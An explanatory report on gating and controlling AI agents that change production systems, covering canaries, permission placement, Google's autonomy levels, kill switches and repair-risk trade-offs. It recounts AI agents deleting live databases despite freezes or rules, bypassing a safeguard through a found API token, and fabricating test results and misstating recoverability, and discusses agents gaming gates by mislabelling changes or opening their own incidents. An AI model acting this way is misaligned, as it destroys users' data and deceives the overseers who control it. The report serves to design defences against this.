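CloudKitchens reports that its canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025, 82% more than in the previous quarter, while the number of canary releases rose by 28%. At first, any failed check triggered a rollback, and many of these rollbacks were needless. Now only proven checks trigger rollbacks, while newer ones alert an engineer or just record the result.

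### What changes when agents write the changes

At 39 minutes per change, one canary can test about 37 changes a day in sequence, which is more than enough for the shop's usual 20. But Bhati cites a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate that commits (saved sets of code changes) rise by 180% once developers have adopted autonomous agents. If the shop's releases grew as much, it would have 56 a day, and the queue would grow by about 19 a day.

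Delays begin well before the canary is full. If changes arrive at random times, the average wait for a canary is 23 minutes at 20 changes a day, 87 minutes at 30 and six and a half hours at 35. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) found a similar effect in a simulation of software teams. AI sped up delivery for teams with spare capacity to review and deploy code, but teams without that capacity had lead times at least five times as long as before.

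Google strongly advises against running several canaries at once, even though it would clear the queue, because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's results. If two changes reach the same servers and errors rise, a simple comparison can't show which change caused them.

Azure had more than 300 deployments a day, so Gandalf had to work out which change caused a fault. It counts each fault as a vote against every change that reached the same machine beforehand, giving more weight to recent changes. Faults that were already occurring before a change count in that change's favour. Gandalf then calculates the share of faulty machines that had received each change and excludes any change below 80%. If 50 machines crash, and 45 of them (90%) had received change A but only 20 (40%) had received change B, Gandalf would exclude B and attribute the crashes to A.

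This fails when two changes reach the same machines at nearly the same time. Random assignment is more reliable. If the shop gives each new feature to its own random half of customers, feature B will be equally common among customers with and without feature A, so B can't explain a difference between the two groups. Uber built a system that uses such experiments to identify the feature causing a problem and roll it back. It suits features that engineers can switch on separately, but not an operating-system update.

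An agent can also undermine a canary by quickly patching a small problem partway through, because the result then no longer describes a single version. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes canaries for agents that modify themselves, forbids changes to the version under test and generally treats each new version as a fresh candidate. An agent could also influence the result by choosing the metrics or the control group, so it should control neither.

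### Adaptive rollouts

Google expects its current rollout methods to become too slow. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that organisations want to quadruple the number of code changes, and argue that fixed waiting periods and standard canaries will become bottlenecks. They call for "Adaptive Progressive Rollouts", which would check the system's health with sensitive automated tests at machine speed. They want the same for data-processing pipelines, where a faulty change can pass bad data to other systems.

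Google gives no design or results for this, but the methods above suggest what it could involve. The shop could use sequential tests to stop harmful changes within seconds, and widen the rollout as evidence accumulates instead of at fixed times. The nine-minute rollout would allow 160 changes a day, and risk scores like Meta's could send the riskiest changes through a longer rollout. The shop could also save time by adjusting for known differences between devices. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) reports that this reduced the time needed to reach a result in a streaming company's canary.

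None of this shortens the time a slow fault takes to appear. A memory leak that crashes a server after ten hours will pass a nine-minute canary however good the statistics are. A faster rollout therefore needs monitoring that continues after the change reaches everyone and a way to remove the change later.

### When a rollback removes other people's fixes

A change is harder to remove once others have followed it. Suppose a fault appears 24 hours after the release of the change that caused it. At 56 changes a day, returning the shop to the last version known to be good would also remove about 55 later changes, which might include a security patch. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem" (a pull request is a proposed code change).

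They recommend feature flags, switches that turn off one piece of code without reinstalling the program. Turning off a flag leaves the other 55 changes in place and takes effect almost immediately. But somebody has to add the flag before the fault appears, and the code has to work with it off. An agent could add a flag to every risky change it writes, and the gate could block a change that lacks one.

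Google also recommends having AI write and deploy a targeted repair, known as fixing forward. This keeps the later changes too, but the repair is new code that, unlike the old version, has never run on the live system. Google reports no results for this method. If the fault is doing serious harm and the later changes are minor, a full rollback is probably still the better choice. The gate should at least list what a rollback would remove and, if that includes a security fix, ask an engineer.

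### Harm that a canary misses

Some faults appear only after the canary has passed. In one of Gandalf's cases, machines crashed between 24 and 72 hours after an update to their network software. In another, an update deleted an important folder without causing immediate trouble. When a later update tried to use the folder, Gandalf attributed the fault to that update instead of the earlier one.

Some faults may also appear only after a particular event. Willison (2025) quotes Google's account of its June 2025 cloud outage. On 29 May, Google began a region-by-region release of new code for checking usage limits. The faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change. Nobody made such a change during the rollout, so every region looked healthy. When one was made on 12 June, the code, which had no feature flag, failed. More time at each stage would not have exposed the fault, but making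 the policy change in the first region would have.

Small regressions can accumulate over many releases without causing any single canary to fail. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) found that engineers reverted AI-written code less often than human-written code. But by early 2026, the AI-written code's use of computing power had grown to about 1.31 times its starting level, compared with 1.25 for human-written code. Google advises against relying on processor use in canaries because it is noisy, so a gate that follows this advice could miss the trend. A monthly comparison would be more likely to reveal it.

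Other faults don't affect the metrics, or affect them in the wrong direction. Dauginis and Chen explain that if a new version accidentally removes an endpoint, an address where the service accepts one kind of request, the canary has no measurements for that endpoint to compare with the control group's. In other cases, a new version changed the format of shared data so that only the canary could read it. The old servers began to fail, which made the canary look healthier. CloudKitchens now also checks whether whole operations succeed across its most important services.

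### Actions that cannot be staged or undone

Progressive delivery works best when an action can start small and the gate can reverse it. Many agent actions lack one or both of these properties.

| Action by the shop's agent | Can it start small? | Can the gate undo it? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release a new checkout page | Yes | Yes | Canary and automatic rollback |
| Refund 10,000 customers | Yes | Not reliably | Refund 20, check them, then continue |
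| Change a setting that every region reads at once | No | Yes, but the harm may already have spread | Test on a copy, then ask an engineer |
| Delete the only copy of the order records | Yes, but the first stage already destroys data | No | Refuse, or hide the records first |

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* points out that restoring an earlier configuration doesn't undo irreversible effects outside the system. If the agent refunds the wrong customers, reinstalling its previous version won't recover the money. The shop would need a compensating action, such as asking for repayment, which may only partly work.

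Splitting deletion into two actions can often make it safer. The agent first makes the records unavailable but keeps them for 30 days. If a service needs them, the gate can restore them at once. The agent should not be permitted to erase the records before the 30 days end, even if every health signal is good, because a service that reads them only once a month would not yet have failed.

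## Where must the gate sit so that an agent cannot skip it?

A gate protects a system only if the agent has no other way to carry out the action. In July 2025, an agent deleted a live database during a freeze that existed only as a written instruction.

### Replit: a freeze in words

Replit is a platform where people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, had been building an app with it for nine days when the agent deleted his production database, which held his live data. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* dates the deletion to 18 July 2025. According to SaaStr, the database contained records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, eleven times in capital letters.

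The agent could delete the data because Replit used the same database for development and live customers, and the agent had direct access to it. SaaStr says enforcing a true freeze was "simply impossible" on the platform, so Lemkin could only ask the agent for one. The agent also reportedly made up test results and told him he couldn't recover the data, though he later did.

Fortune reports that the agent later wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned empty results. Models generate such explanations after the event, so they are weak evidence of the real cause.

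Replit soon separated the development and production databases. Its agent can no longer modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only copy, according to Replit's documentation. Changes to the structure of the development database still reach production when the user publishes the app, but Replit flags any that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

These new limits are permissions, so they would have prevented the deletion without any health signal. A gate that checked only health would have let the command through if the database's health measurements were normal. Nobody has published measurements from before the deletion, and Lemkin's decision to impose the freeze was not a response to a health reading.

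### Kiro: whose permissions?

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending, failed in one region in mainland China. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, which had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, although AWS would normally require it.

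Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls" and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It described the disruption as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and said no customers had contacted it about the problem. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

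The newspaper reported a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon said the claim that this outage affected AWS was "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in the company.

The two accounts of the December outage differ mainly over blame. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, but it didn't deny that Kiro had made the change. In both accounts, the change went ahead because the credentials allowed it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, so a second person must review such a change whether an engineer or an agent proposes it.

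Neither account describes the health of Cost Explorer before Kiro acted. One senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an agent "resolve an issue without intervention", so a health gate might have detected a fault and sent the change to someone for approval. But it might equally have found nothing unusual.

### PocketOS: a safeguard on only one route

In a third case, an agent missed a safeguard that did exist. In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, when it deleted the company's database in nine seconds. According to Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, the agent had a rule against running destructive commands without the user's explicit approval. The outage lasted more than 30 hours.

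The database was hosted on Railway. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab explains that the company's dashboard kept deleted data for 48 hours so customers could recover it. But the agent found an access token on the user's machine and sent the delete command straight to Railway's API. The API, which programs use instead of the dashboard, deleted data immediately. The token also gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway offers tokens limited to one project.

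Railway recovered the data and added the 48-hour delay to the API. The delay now protects against any program that deletes data. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) gives "a runaway script or an overeager agent" as examples.

### Three places for the check

The online shop could put its rule about draining servers in the agent's prompt, in the code of the agent's tools, or in a separate service that holds the credentials for the load balancer.

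A rule in the prompt can save time, because an agent that follows it won't propose drains that the gate would refuse. But the agent's credentials still work when it ignores or forgets the rule, as they did at Replit and PocketOS. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* treats defences in the prompt as good practice, but argues that every real control must hold even if an attacker has taken over the agent.

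A check in the tool code is stronger. The shop could give its agent a drain command that calculates the load on the other groups and stops if that load is too high. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes an assistant with several such checks. The assistant chooses from a fixed set of commands, a policy layer can forbid some of them at busy times, and an engineer must confirm each change.

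This works as long as the agent has to use the tool. If it can also run ordinary commands on the same machine, it may be able to read the tool's credential and contact the load balancer directly, or edit the check. This can happen without bad intent, because an agent that gets an error from one command may try another way to finish its task. Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that is also a setting in the tool, and users can configure which actions Kiro may take.

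If the gate is a separate service, the agent has no credential for the load balancer. It sends a request to the service, which makes the change only if the check passes. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, agents can't even reach the cluster's control interface over the network. Their requests go through a gateway to tool servers, which hold the credentials and never return them to the agent. The gateway checks the details of each request as well as the name of the tool, because the same tool might routinely set a program to run five copies or shut it down by setting the number to zero.

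| Where the check runs | What it relies on | How an action can bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's prompt | The agent following the rule | Any command that its credentials permit |
| The agent's tool code | The agent using that tool | Another route with the same credential, or a change to the code |
| A separate service with the credentials | The agent having no other credential | A forgotten token, or a route that skips the service |

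The design therefore has a second check, in the control interface itself, that refuses deletions and reductions to zero copies from any agent identity. This check still works if an agent uses a stolen token to get around the gateway. But it examines only the request, not the system's health, so the agent could still make a permitted change at a dangerous time. The shop could prevent this by having its load balancer accept drains only from the gate's own identity.

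A separate service is one more component that can fail. If the shop's gate stops working, its agents can't make repairs, so engineers need access that doesn't go through the gate. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives no measurements of how many harmful actions its design stops or how much delay it adds.

### Google's autonomy levels

Google uses a separate service for its operations agents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain that an agent must not use its developers' standing credentials, because a single bad prompt could then take down systems worldwide. Instead, each agent has its own identity and receives only the permissions it needs, when it needs them. By contrast, the AWS tools in the Financial Times report had whatever permissions the engineer had.

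Google describes how much an agent may do without a person in five levels:

| Level | Monitors | Investigates | Approves | Carries out | Directs a whole repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Software | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Software | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial autonomy | Software | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| L3, high autonomy | Software | Software | Software | Software | Person |
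| L4, full autonomy | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

The written definition of L0 gives monitoring to people too, but Google's table assigns it to software.

Moving from L2 to L3 removes the person who approves each action, so Google permits L3 only for specific, well-defined situations. At L4, an agent can plan a series of actions, watch their effects, change its approach and manage an incident until the system is stable again.

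Agents start at L2 and must earn L3 by proposing the right repairs for past incidents that human experts have checked. A proposal counts as correct only if it matches the exact details, such as which version of which program to roll back. Google doesn't publish the success rate it requires, but showing with 95% confidence that an agent's error rate is below 1% would take 299 correct proposals in a row. For a type of incident that happens once a week, collecting that evidence would take almost six years. L3 is therefore easiest to justify for common, repetitive faults.

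### One request through Actus

Google's agents send their requests to a service called Actus, which checks each action and carries it out. If the shop had a similar service, the 3 a.m. drain from the faulty group of servers would go through these steps:

1. **Plan.** The agent looks up the repairs available to it and asks to drain the faulty group at L3. Actus fills in the missing details and turns the request into an exact plan.
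2. **Dry run.** Actus predicts the result without changing anything. Each of the other two groups would go from 333 to 500 requests per second, half of what it can handle.
3. **Open incident.** Actus confirms that the action is aimed at an incident that is still open.
4. **Concurrent actions.** It looks for other changes in progress. If another agent were restarting servers in one of the remaining groups, the drain could overload the rest.
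5. **Execution.** If the checks pass and nothing else looks abnormal, Actus drains the group without asking anyone.
6. **Follow-up.** Actus keeps querying the infrastructure to find out whether the drain succeeded or failed.

Google requires every tool meant for agents to support a dry run, which gives the agent, the safety checks and any human reviewer the expected result before anything changes. The prediction depends on the information behind it, so an outdated dependency map would make the dry run inaccurate too.

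Actus requires an open incident as evidence that a repair is needed, whereas a deployment freeze blocks changes because of an incident. The open-incident check can stop an agent that has drifted from its task. A similar check might have stopped the PocketOS deletion, because the agent was doing routine work and would have had to point to an incident that justified deleting the database. But the check is useful only if the agent can't open an incident itself to justify its action.

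Google also limits how fast changes happen and checks that there is enough capacity, whether the request comes from a person or an agent.

### How an abnormal state brings in a human

Even when an agent qualifies for L3, Actus lowers the request to L2 if it detects a high risk score or an abnormal state in production. It then holds the action and prompts an engineer for approval. Google's risk assessment considers releases in progress, the remaining error budget, active incidents and the time of day.

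This makes Actus a health gate. The shop's drain would run at L3 at 3 a.m. and drop to L2 at 4 p.m. At the evening peak, the capacity check should refuse the drain rather than leave the decision to an engineer who might approve it in a hurry.

Bringing in an engineer takes time. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas report that Google's engineers typically have a five-minute target just for acknowledging an alert. But even if the shop's faulty group failed every request, a five-minute wait would do only as much harm as 100 seconds of full outage.

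The rule for "abnormal" also needs care, because agents that repair systems work mostly when something is wrong. If any unusual reading lowered a request to L2, the errors in the faulty group would make the drain meant to stop them require approval. The shop's gate should therefore distinguish the fault the agent is fixing from faults elsewhere that could make the repair dangerous. Google doesn't explain how Actus makes this distinction, how often it lowers a request, or what happens if no engineer answers.

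### The Red Button

Engineers also need a way to stop agents when the automatic checks have missed something. Actus has an emergency "Red Button" that lets engineers pause every agent action in progress, block new ones or withdraw L3 from all agents at once. Withdrawing L3 is the mildest option, since agents can still investigate and propose repairs but need approval to carry them out.

The name comes from an older practice at Google, which describes a "Big Red Button" as a simple action that ideally reverses whatever caused the trouble. Pausing doesn't reverse anything, so the engineer needs to see where each action stopped and decide whether to finish or undo it. For example, if an engineer pauses the shop's drain halfway through, some customers will still be using the faulty servers.

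*Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a similar switch that cancels an agent's identity and its sessions with the gateway. The gateway is the agent's only route to the cluster, so the agent can't start anything new there even if its program is still running. The switch would not have helped PocketOS, because the agent used a token that belonged to the customer's account and nobody could have pressed a button within nine seconds.

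### The gap between checking and acting

A system's condition can change after a check but before the action takes effect, which programmers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas give the example of a rollback, which is usually safe but may not be while the service is receiving a new configuration. If the configuration starts to arrive just after the check, the agent will act on an outdated result.

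Suppose the shop's agent is about to roll back the checkout service, which means restarting 300 servers at 30 a minute. Each server opens new connections to the stock database when it restarts.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The gate finds no open incident and asks an engineer to approve the rollback |
| 14:02 | The engineer approves it |
| 14:05 | The stock database begins to fail, and a monitor opens an incident |
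| 14:08 | The agent finishes another task and starts the rollback |
| 14:18 | All 300 servers have restarted and added load to the failing database |

Everyone followed the rules, but the rollback made the incident worse. Such a coincidence is unlikely for any one action. If incidents begin at random about once a week, the chance that one begins during an eight-minute gap is 0.08%. But if the agent takes 200 actions a week, each with the same gap, the chance that an incident begins during at least one of those gaps is about 15%. The real figure could be higher, since agents tend to be busiest when systems are in trouble.

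Approvals that expire quickly reduce the risk. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, an approval covers only one exact action and expires after a set time. If the shop's approvals lasted five minutes, this one would have expired at 14:07, a minute before the agent tried to use it. The shop still needs a limit on the age of the health reading, since an engineer can give a new approval based on an old reading.

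A second check just before execution is more reliable because it doesn't depend on choosing the right expiry time. At 14:08, it would find the open incident and stop the rollback. If the check ran one second before each action, the chance of an incident starting between the check and the action would fall from 15% a week to about 0.03%. The service that carries out the action should run this check, so the agent can't skip it or insert a delay after it. The gate can still miss a fault that monitoring hasn't detected yet.

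Neither remedy helps if the incident begins during the rollback, which takes ten minutes, longer than the original gap. Google requires agent actions to be easy to interrupt, so the shop could repeat the health check after every batch of 30 servers. If the database began to fail at 14:11, the gate could stop the rollback after 90 servers instead of 300. Both versions of the checkout service would then have to work side by side until the incident was over.

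Some actions finish too quickly to interrupt, but a delay before their effects become permanent can leave time to undo them. Railway, for example, now waits 48 hours before permanently removing deleted data.

### Do more requests lead to careless approval?

Each of these safeguards can send more requests to people. Expired approvals need renewing, a failed second check may need a decision, and every drop from L3 to L2 takes an engineer's time. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* lists approval fatigue, the habit of approving by reflex, as a risk that its design doesn't remove. Papapanagiotou and colleagues similarly expect code reviewers to tire and approve changes without proper checks as agents write four to ten times as much code.

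A gate that sends fewer actions for review can therefore catch more harmful ones. Suppose the shop's agents propose 100 changes a day and the gate sends only the riskiest ten to an engineer. If the ten include 80% of the harmful changes and the engineer spots 90% of those, the shop catches 72% of all harmful changes. At three minutes each, the reviews take half an hour. Reviewing all 100 would take five hours and would catch more harmful changes only if the engineer still spotted more than 72% of them.

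With health gates, one abnormal reading can lower many agents' requests to L2 at once. If 40 requests arrive within ten minutes of an incident and each takes two minutes to review, one engineer needs 80 minutes to clear the queue. That engineer may also be trying to fix the incident. When the engineer answers the last request, the readings behind it are more than an hour old, which brings back the gap between checking and acting.

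The shop could avoid most of this queue by postponing changes unrelated to the incident, so that only possible repairs reach the engineer. It could also make each request easier to judge. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the reviewer sees who made the request, the reason, the exact command and a dry run of its effects. The dry run deserves more attention than the reason, which the agent may have written and which could sound convincing even when it is wrong.

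Papapanagiotou and colleagues want people to review designs and policies instead of every line of code. In the shop, engineers would similarly agree once on when a drain is safe and let the gate apply that rule. This would avoid many approvals, but a mistake in the rule would affect every drain until somebody noticed it.

Neither work measures how quickly reviewers become careless, so the shop would have to test its own engineers. It could occasionally add a harmful request that can't run and record whether the engineer rejects it. If engineers approved many of these requests, the approval step would be adding delay but little protection, and the shop should have the gate refuse the most dangerous actions automatically.

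## Should an agent be stopped or allowed to act when the system is already failing?

Poor system health is a reason to stop ordinary changes, but an agent that repairs systems is most useful when health is poor. Suppose the online shop's checkout starts to fail 20% of orders just after a release. One agent asks to publish a new product page, and another asks to roll the release back. If the gate blocks every change during the incident, it also blocks the rollback and orders keep failing, but if it allows every change, the new page might cause a second fault. The two requests need different rules, and even for the rollback there are good reasons both to hold the agent back and to let it act.

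### Why hold a repair agent back?

An agent may misdiagnose the problem, especially when several things are broken at once. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) ran three online applications with about six faults active at a time. Depending on the application, between 39% and 76% of alerts could have come from more than one active fault. An agent that picks the wrong fault may restart a healthy service and leave the broken one alone.

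A failing system also has little spare capacity to absorb a mistake. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's Exchange email service failed worldwide. Microsoft (2026) blames a hidden Windows defect that made the servers in front of Exchange stop responding under heavy load. The load was high because some servers were down for planned maintenance, traffic from Teams had moved onto the rest, and North America was at its daily peak. According to Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026), nearly 14% of the servers' capacity was already out of service. Automatically redirected traffic then spread the failure until more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. An agent that took a working server out for a restart during the collapse would have added to the load on the others.

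The agent can also get in people's way. During the Exchange outage, engineers sent more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats and struggled to keep track of each other's theories and decisions, according to Reuters' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026). An agent making its own changes would have given them one more thing to track. If an engineer at the shop drains one group of servers while an agent restarts another, nobody can tell which action changed the error rate.

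### Why let it act?

The main argument for letting an agent act is that some failures develop faster than people can respond. Infoblox found that Exchange traffic collapsed at 32 locations, and that half of them lost more than half their normal traffic within 14 minutes. An engineer who took five minutes to acknowledge the alert would have had only nine of those minutes left to understand a failure that was already spreading across continents.

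Delay can also make a repair harder. In one outage, email programs and phones kept trying to reconnect, so connection attempts rose as much as 68% above normal while responses fell to about 73% below. When servers came back, the waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed them again. Researchers call this a metastable failure, in which the backlog keeps the system down even after the original fault is gone. Service took almost 18 hours to return to normal. Cutting traffic in the first few minutes might have prevented the backlog, but no one has shown that an agent would have chosen to do that.

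### What is a ten-minute wait worth?

The choice between acting and waiting depends on what a delay costs, what a harmful mistake costs, and how much less often a person makes one. Let D be the cost of waiting for a person and H the cost of a harmful error. If the agent makes a harmful error with probability pₐ and the person with probability pₕ, the average costs are:

- Agent acts alone: pₐ × H
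- Agent waits for a person: D + pₕ × H

Acting alone is cheaper when pₐ − pₕ < D / H. Suppose that waiting ten minutes costs the shop $10,000 (D) and a wrong action costs $500,000 (H). Then D / H is 0.02, so the agent should act alone only if its chance of a harmful error is less than 2 percentage points above the person's. With error rates of 5% for the agent and 4% for the person, acting costs $25,000 on average and waiting costs $30,000, including the person's errors. If the agent's rate were 8%, acting would cost $40,000, so the agent should wait.

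The limit changes a great deal with the situation.

| Situation | Cost of waiting | Cost of a harmful error | Largest acceptable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | $10,000 | $500,000 | 2 points |
| The engineer needs 30 minutes | $30,000 | $500,000 | 6 points |
| The action affects one server of many | $10,000 | $20,000 | 50 points |
| A minor fault, but a far-reaching repair | $500 | $500,000 | 0.1 points |

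Often the person only reviews the agent's proposal, so the gap depends on how many harmful proposals the reviewer catches. A reviewer who catches 90% of them reduces the error rate from pₐ to 0.1 × pₐ. In the first example, the agent should then act alone only if its own error rate is below 2.2%. If a tired reviewer catches only half, the limit rises to 4% because waiting prevents fewer errors.

The formula assumes that the agent and the person are equally likely to fix the fault when they do no harm. An agent that spends ten minutes on a useless fix also costs the shop $10,000 if nobody else is working on the problem. The shop can avoid most of this cost by calling an engineer when the agent starts.

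### How should the gate sort actions?

Few operators know these losses and probabilities precisely, but a gate can approximate the calculation by sorting actions. An action's purpose determines whether delaying it does harm. For example, delaying a rollback loses orders, but delaying a product page usually doesn't. The action's reversibility and blast radius determine how much harm a mistake would do.

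An action's estimated chance of success can't replace measures of its blast radius and reversibility. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares restarting a database with clearing a cache. Both might have a 70% chance of fixing a fault, but a failed restart does far more harm. On scales from 0 to 1, the restart has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, while clearing the cache scores 0.10 and 0.98.

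During the checkout incident, the shop's gate might answer like this:

| Requested action | Purpose | Can the gate undo it? | Blast radius | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a new product page | Ordinary change | Yes | One page | Wait until the incident ends |
| Turn off the feature released just before the errors | Repair | At once | One feature | Allow, and tell the engineer |
| Restart one of 50 checkout servers | Repair | No, but the server returns within minutes | 2% of capacity | Allow once |
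| Roll back the whole checkout service | Repair | Yes, but slowly | All orders | Ask a human |
| Restart the order database | Repair | Not for orders in progress | Every service that uses it | Ask a human |

Purpose is the easiest of the three for an agent to get wrong or misstate. If repairs face looser rules, an agent can finish its task more easily by calling any change a repair. It could describe the new product page as a fix for slow loading, perhaps by mistake.

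*SRE-Marathon* shows how weak such a label can be. Its agents had to cite an incident before they could roll back a service or change its configuration, but they reported those incidents themselves. Reports were also easy to produce. As faults accumulated, one agent went from 3.9 reporting calls per visit to 35.5, while taking few actions. The shop's gate should therefore require both an incident that the agent did not open itself and a repair from a list of known mitigations. Afterwards, it can check whether the failing measurement improved. New code would stay off the list, so an engineer would have to approve it even when it is the repair.

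### Google's AI Operator

Google's AI Operator needs an engineer's approval for critical operations but acts alone in minor incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say the aim is to automate the response to routine, predictable incidents, such as a local capacity shortage or a type of task failure known to be temporary.

If AI Operator can't find the root cause, or the situation falls outside the limits Google has set for it, it immediately calls in an engineer to take over and posts the full history of its investigation. Engineers can follow its reasoning as it works, comment on any step and redirect it. This reduces the interference problem, because the people handling the incident can see what the agent is about to try.

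Severity is only a rough guide to risk. In the cost table, the tightest limit applies to a minor fault with a far-reaching repair, such as restarting the order database because one sales report is slow. Waiting would do almost no harm, and a mistake could stop every order. Google's rule works for minor incidents only if the permitted repairs are minor too. The rule does limit independent action to well-defined cases, and Actus checks each action first.

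Google tests AI Operator by having a language model compare its actions with what human experts would have done. When the agent fails, the same model writes a critique and files a bug report with a plan for improving the agent. Google hasn't published how often AI Operator's repairs work or do harm, so outsiders can't put its error rate into the formula.

### Repair as a choice under a risk limit

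Dai and colleagues built a system that decides whether to intervene as well as how. For each incident, it can carry out a repair, hand over to a person, wait for more evidence or deliberately do nothing. They express the choice as a constrained Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of decisions in which some outcomes have a limit:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε

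Here sₜ is the state of the system at step t, aₜ is the chosen action, and γ gives later steps less weight. The reward r is 1 if the action resolves the incident, 0 for a partial fix or a handover, and negative if the action fails or makes things worse. c is 1 for each false repair, meaning one that fails or worsens the incident, and ε is the highest rate of false repairs that the operator will accept. During training, the penalty for false repairs rises while their rate exceeds ε and falls when the rate is below ε.

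A second check examines each action just before it runs. The system estimates three risks and rejects the action if any one of them is above its threshold:

- **Blast radius:** how far the effects would spread through services that depend on the target. The system learns this from which services showed unusual health readings within 60 seconds of past actions.
- **Irreversibility:** the chance that an attempt to undo the action would fail or take too long.
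- **Uncertainty:** how much five separately trained models disagree about the result.

In one test, a network fault cut off a payment service. A restart best matched the fault, but it could have corrupted payments in progress and spread the problem to six other services. The system rejected the restart because its irreversibility score of 0.59 was above the threshold of 0.55. Instead, the system gradually closed the service's connections, and the incident ended in 52 seconds.

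Dai and colleagues tested the method on Train Ticket, a practice application made of 41 services, by injecting 11 kinds of fault. The table compares the method with a fixed runbook, which always applies the standard action for each type of fault, and with two other systems.

| Method | Incidents resolved | False repairs | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
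| Language model with no risk check | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
| New method, fixed threshold for asking | 77.9% | 12.4% | 43.8% |
| New method in full | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

The full method did best on success and safety, but it exceeded its limit of 10% false repairs. With the limit set to 5%, the measured rate was 7.8%, and the system sent almost half of its decisions to people. An operator should therefore treat the limit, ε, as a target and set it below the rate the service can tolerate.

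The success figures include incidents that a person resolved after a handover, so they don't measure the agent alone. Dai and colleagues also don't specify whether the false-repair figures are shares of all decisions or of the actions each system took. If they are shares of all decisions, as in the formula, then handing a random 36.5% of the runbook's cases to people would have cut its rate from 18.3% to 11.6%, almost as low as the new method's. If they are shares of actions taken, the new method chose much better actions. But in their comparison of methods that each sent about 34% of decisions to people, the new method had 11.4% false repairs and the others had between 13.8% and 14.8%.

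Even on the favourable reading, a rate of 11.2% is high. If a perfect engineer were ten minutes away and the wait cost $10,000, the agent should act alone only if a false repair would cost less than about $89,000 on average. The rate may also differ in live use, because the system learned from a simulated operator's decisions, a quarter of which involved choosing at random.

Dai and colleagues' system asks engineers less often when they are busy, which conflicts with Google's approach. With the engineers' workload at 0.8 on its scale, the system sent only 2.8% of decisions to a person. Google's agents need approval more often when production looks abnormal, which is usually when engineers are busiest. The formula partly supports both approaches. A busy engineer takes longer to answer, so waiting does more harm, but a mistake also does more damage in a system that is already short of capacity.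 The shop could combine the two by letting agents do only small, reversible repairs while engineers are overloaded, and leaving other decisions to the engineers.

### What happens when faults overlap?

In Dai and colleagues' tests, each fault had a single known cause, and the system received a diagnosis before it chose an action. *SRE-Marathon* is much harder. Tian and colleagues injected about 60 faults in an hour, increasingly close together, and then watched for another half hour. Many came from code or configuration changes that had passed basic checks. Each fault lasted 4 to 12 minutes before the researchers removed it. Every two minutes, the agent could read the alerts, investigate and act.

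Each fault is worth up to one point. The agent earns a third for linking the right alerts to an incident, another third for also naming the faulty service and the exact cause, and the last third for then repairing the fault while it is still active. The final score is the average over all faults, multiplied by 100. A single attempt at a forbidden action, such as reading protected passwords, halves it. An agent that diagnosed every fault but repaired none would score 67.

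The best of ten methods scored 41.3. It used fixed rules to group alerts and a language model to diagnose them and plan repairs. A simple runbook that used no language model came second with 33.5. Repair was the weakest stage for every method, and none fixed more than 2.4% of the faults, which is fewer than two per run.

| Method and model | Score | Actions outside the incident's scope | Harm to users, compared with no agent |
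|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 41.3 | 1.4% | 92.1% |
| Runbook, no model | 33.5 | 2.8% | 111.0% |
| ReAct, Kimi K2.5 | 25.4 | 21.7% | 86.9% |
| RAG, Kimi K2.5 | 23.5 | 1.5% | 150.5% |
| ReAct, GPT-5.6 Luna | 16.3 | 34.9% | 100.8% |

The last column shows the number of user requests that failed or took more than 2.5 seconds, as a percentage of the number in an identical run where no agent acted. In 7 of the 19 combinations of method and model, users were worse off with the agent. These results are a strong argument against letting such agents act freely during a complicated outage.

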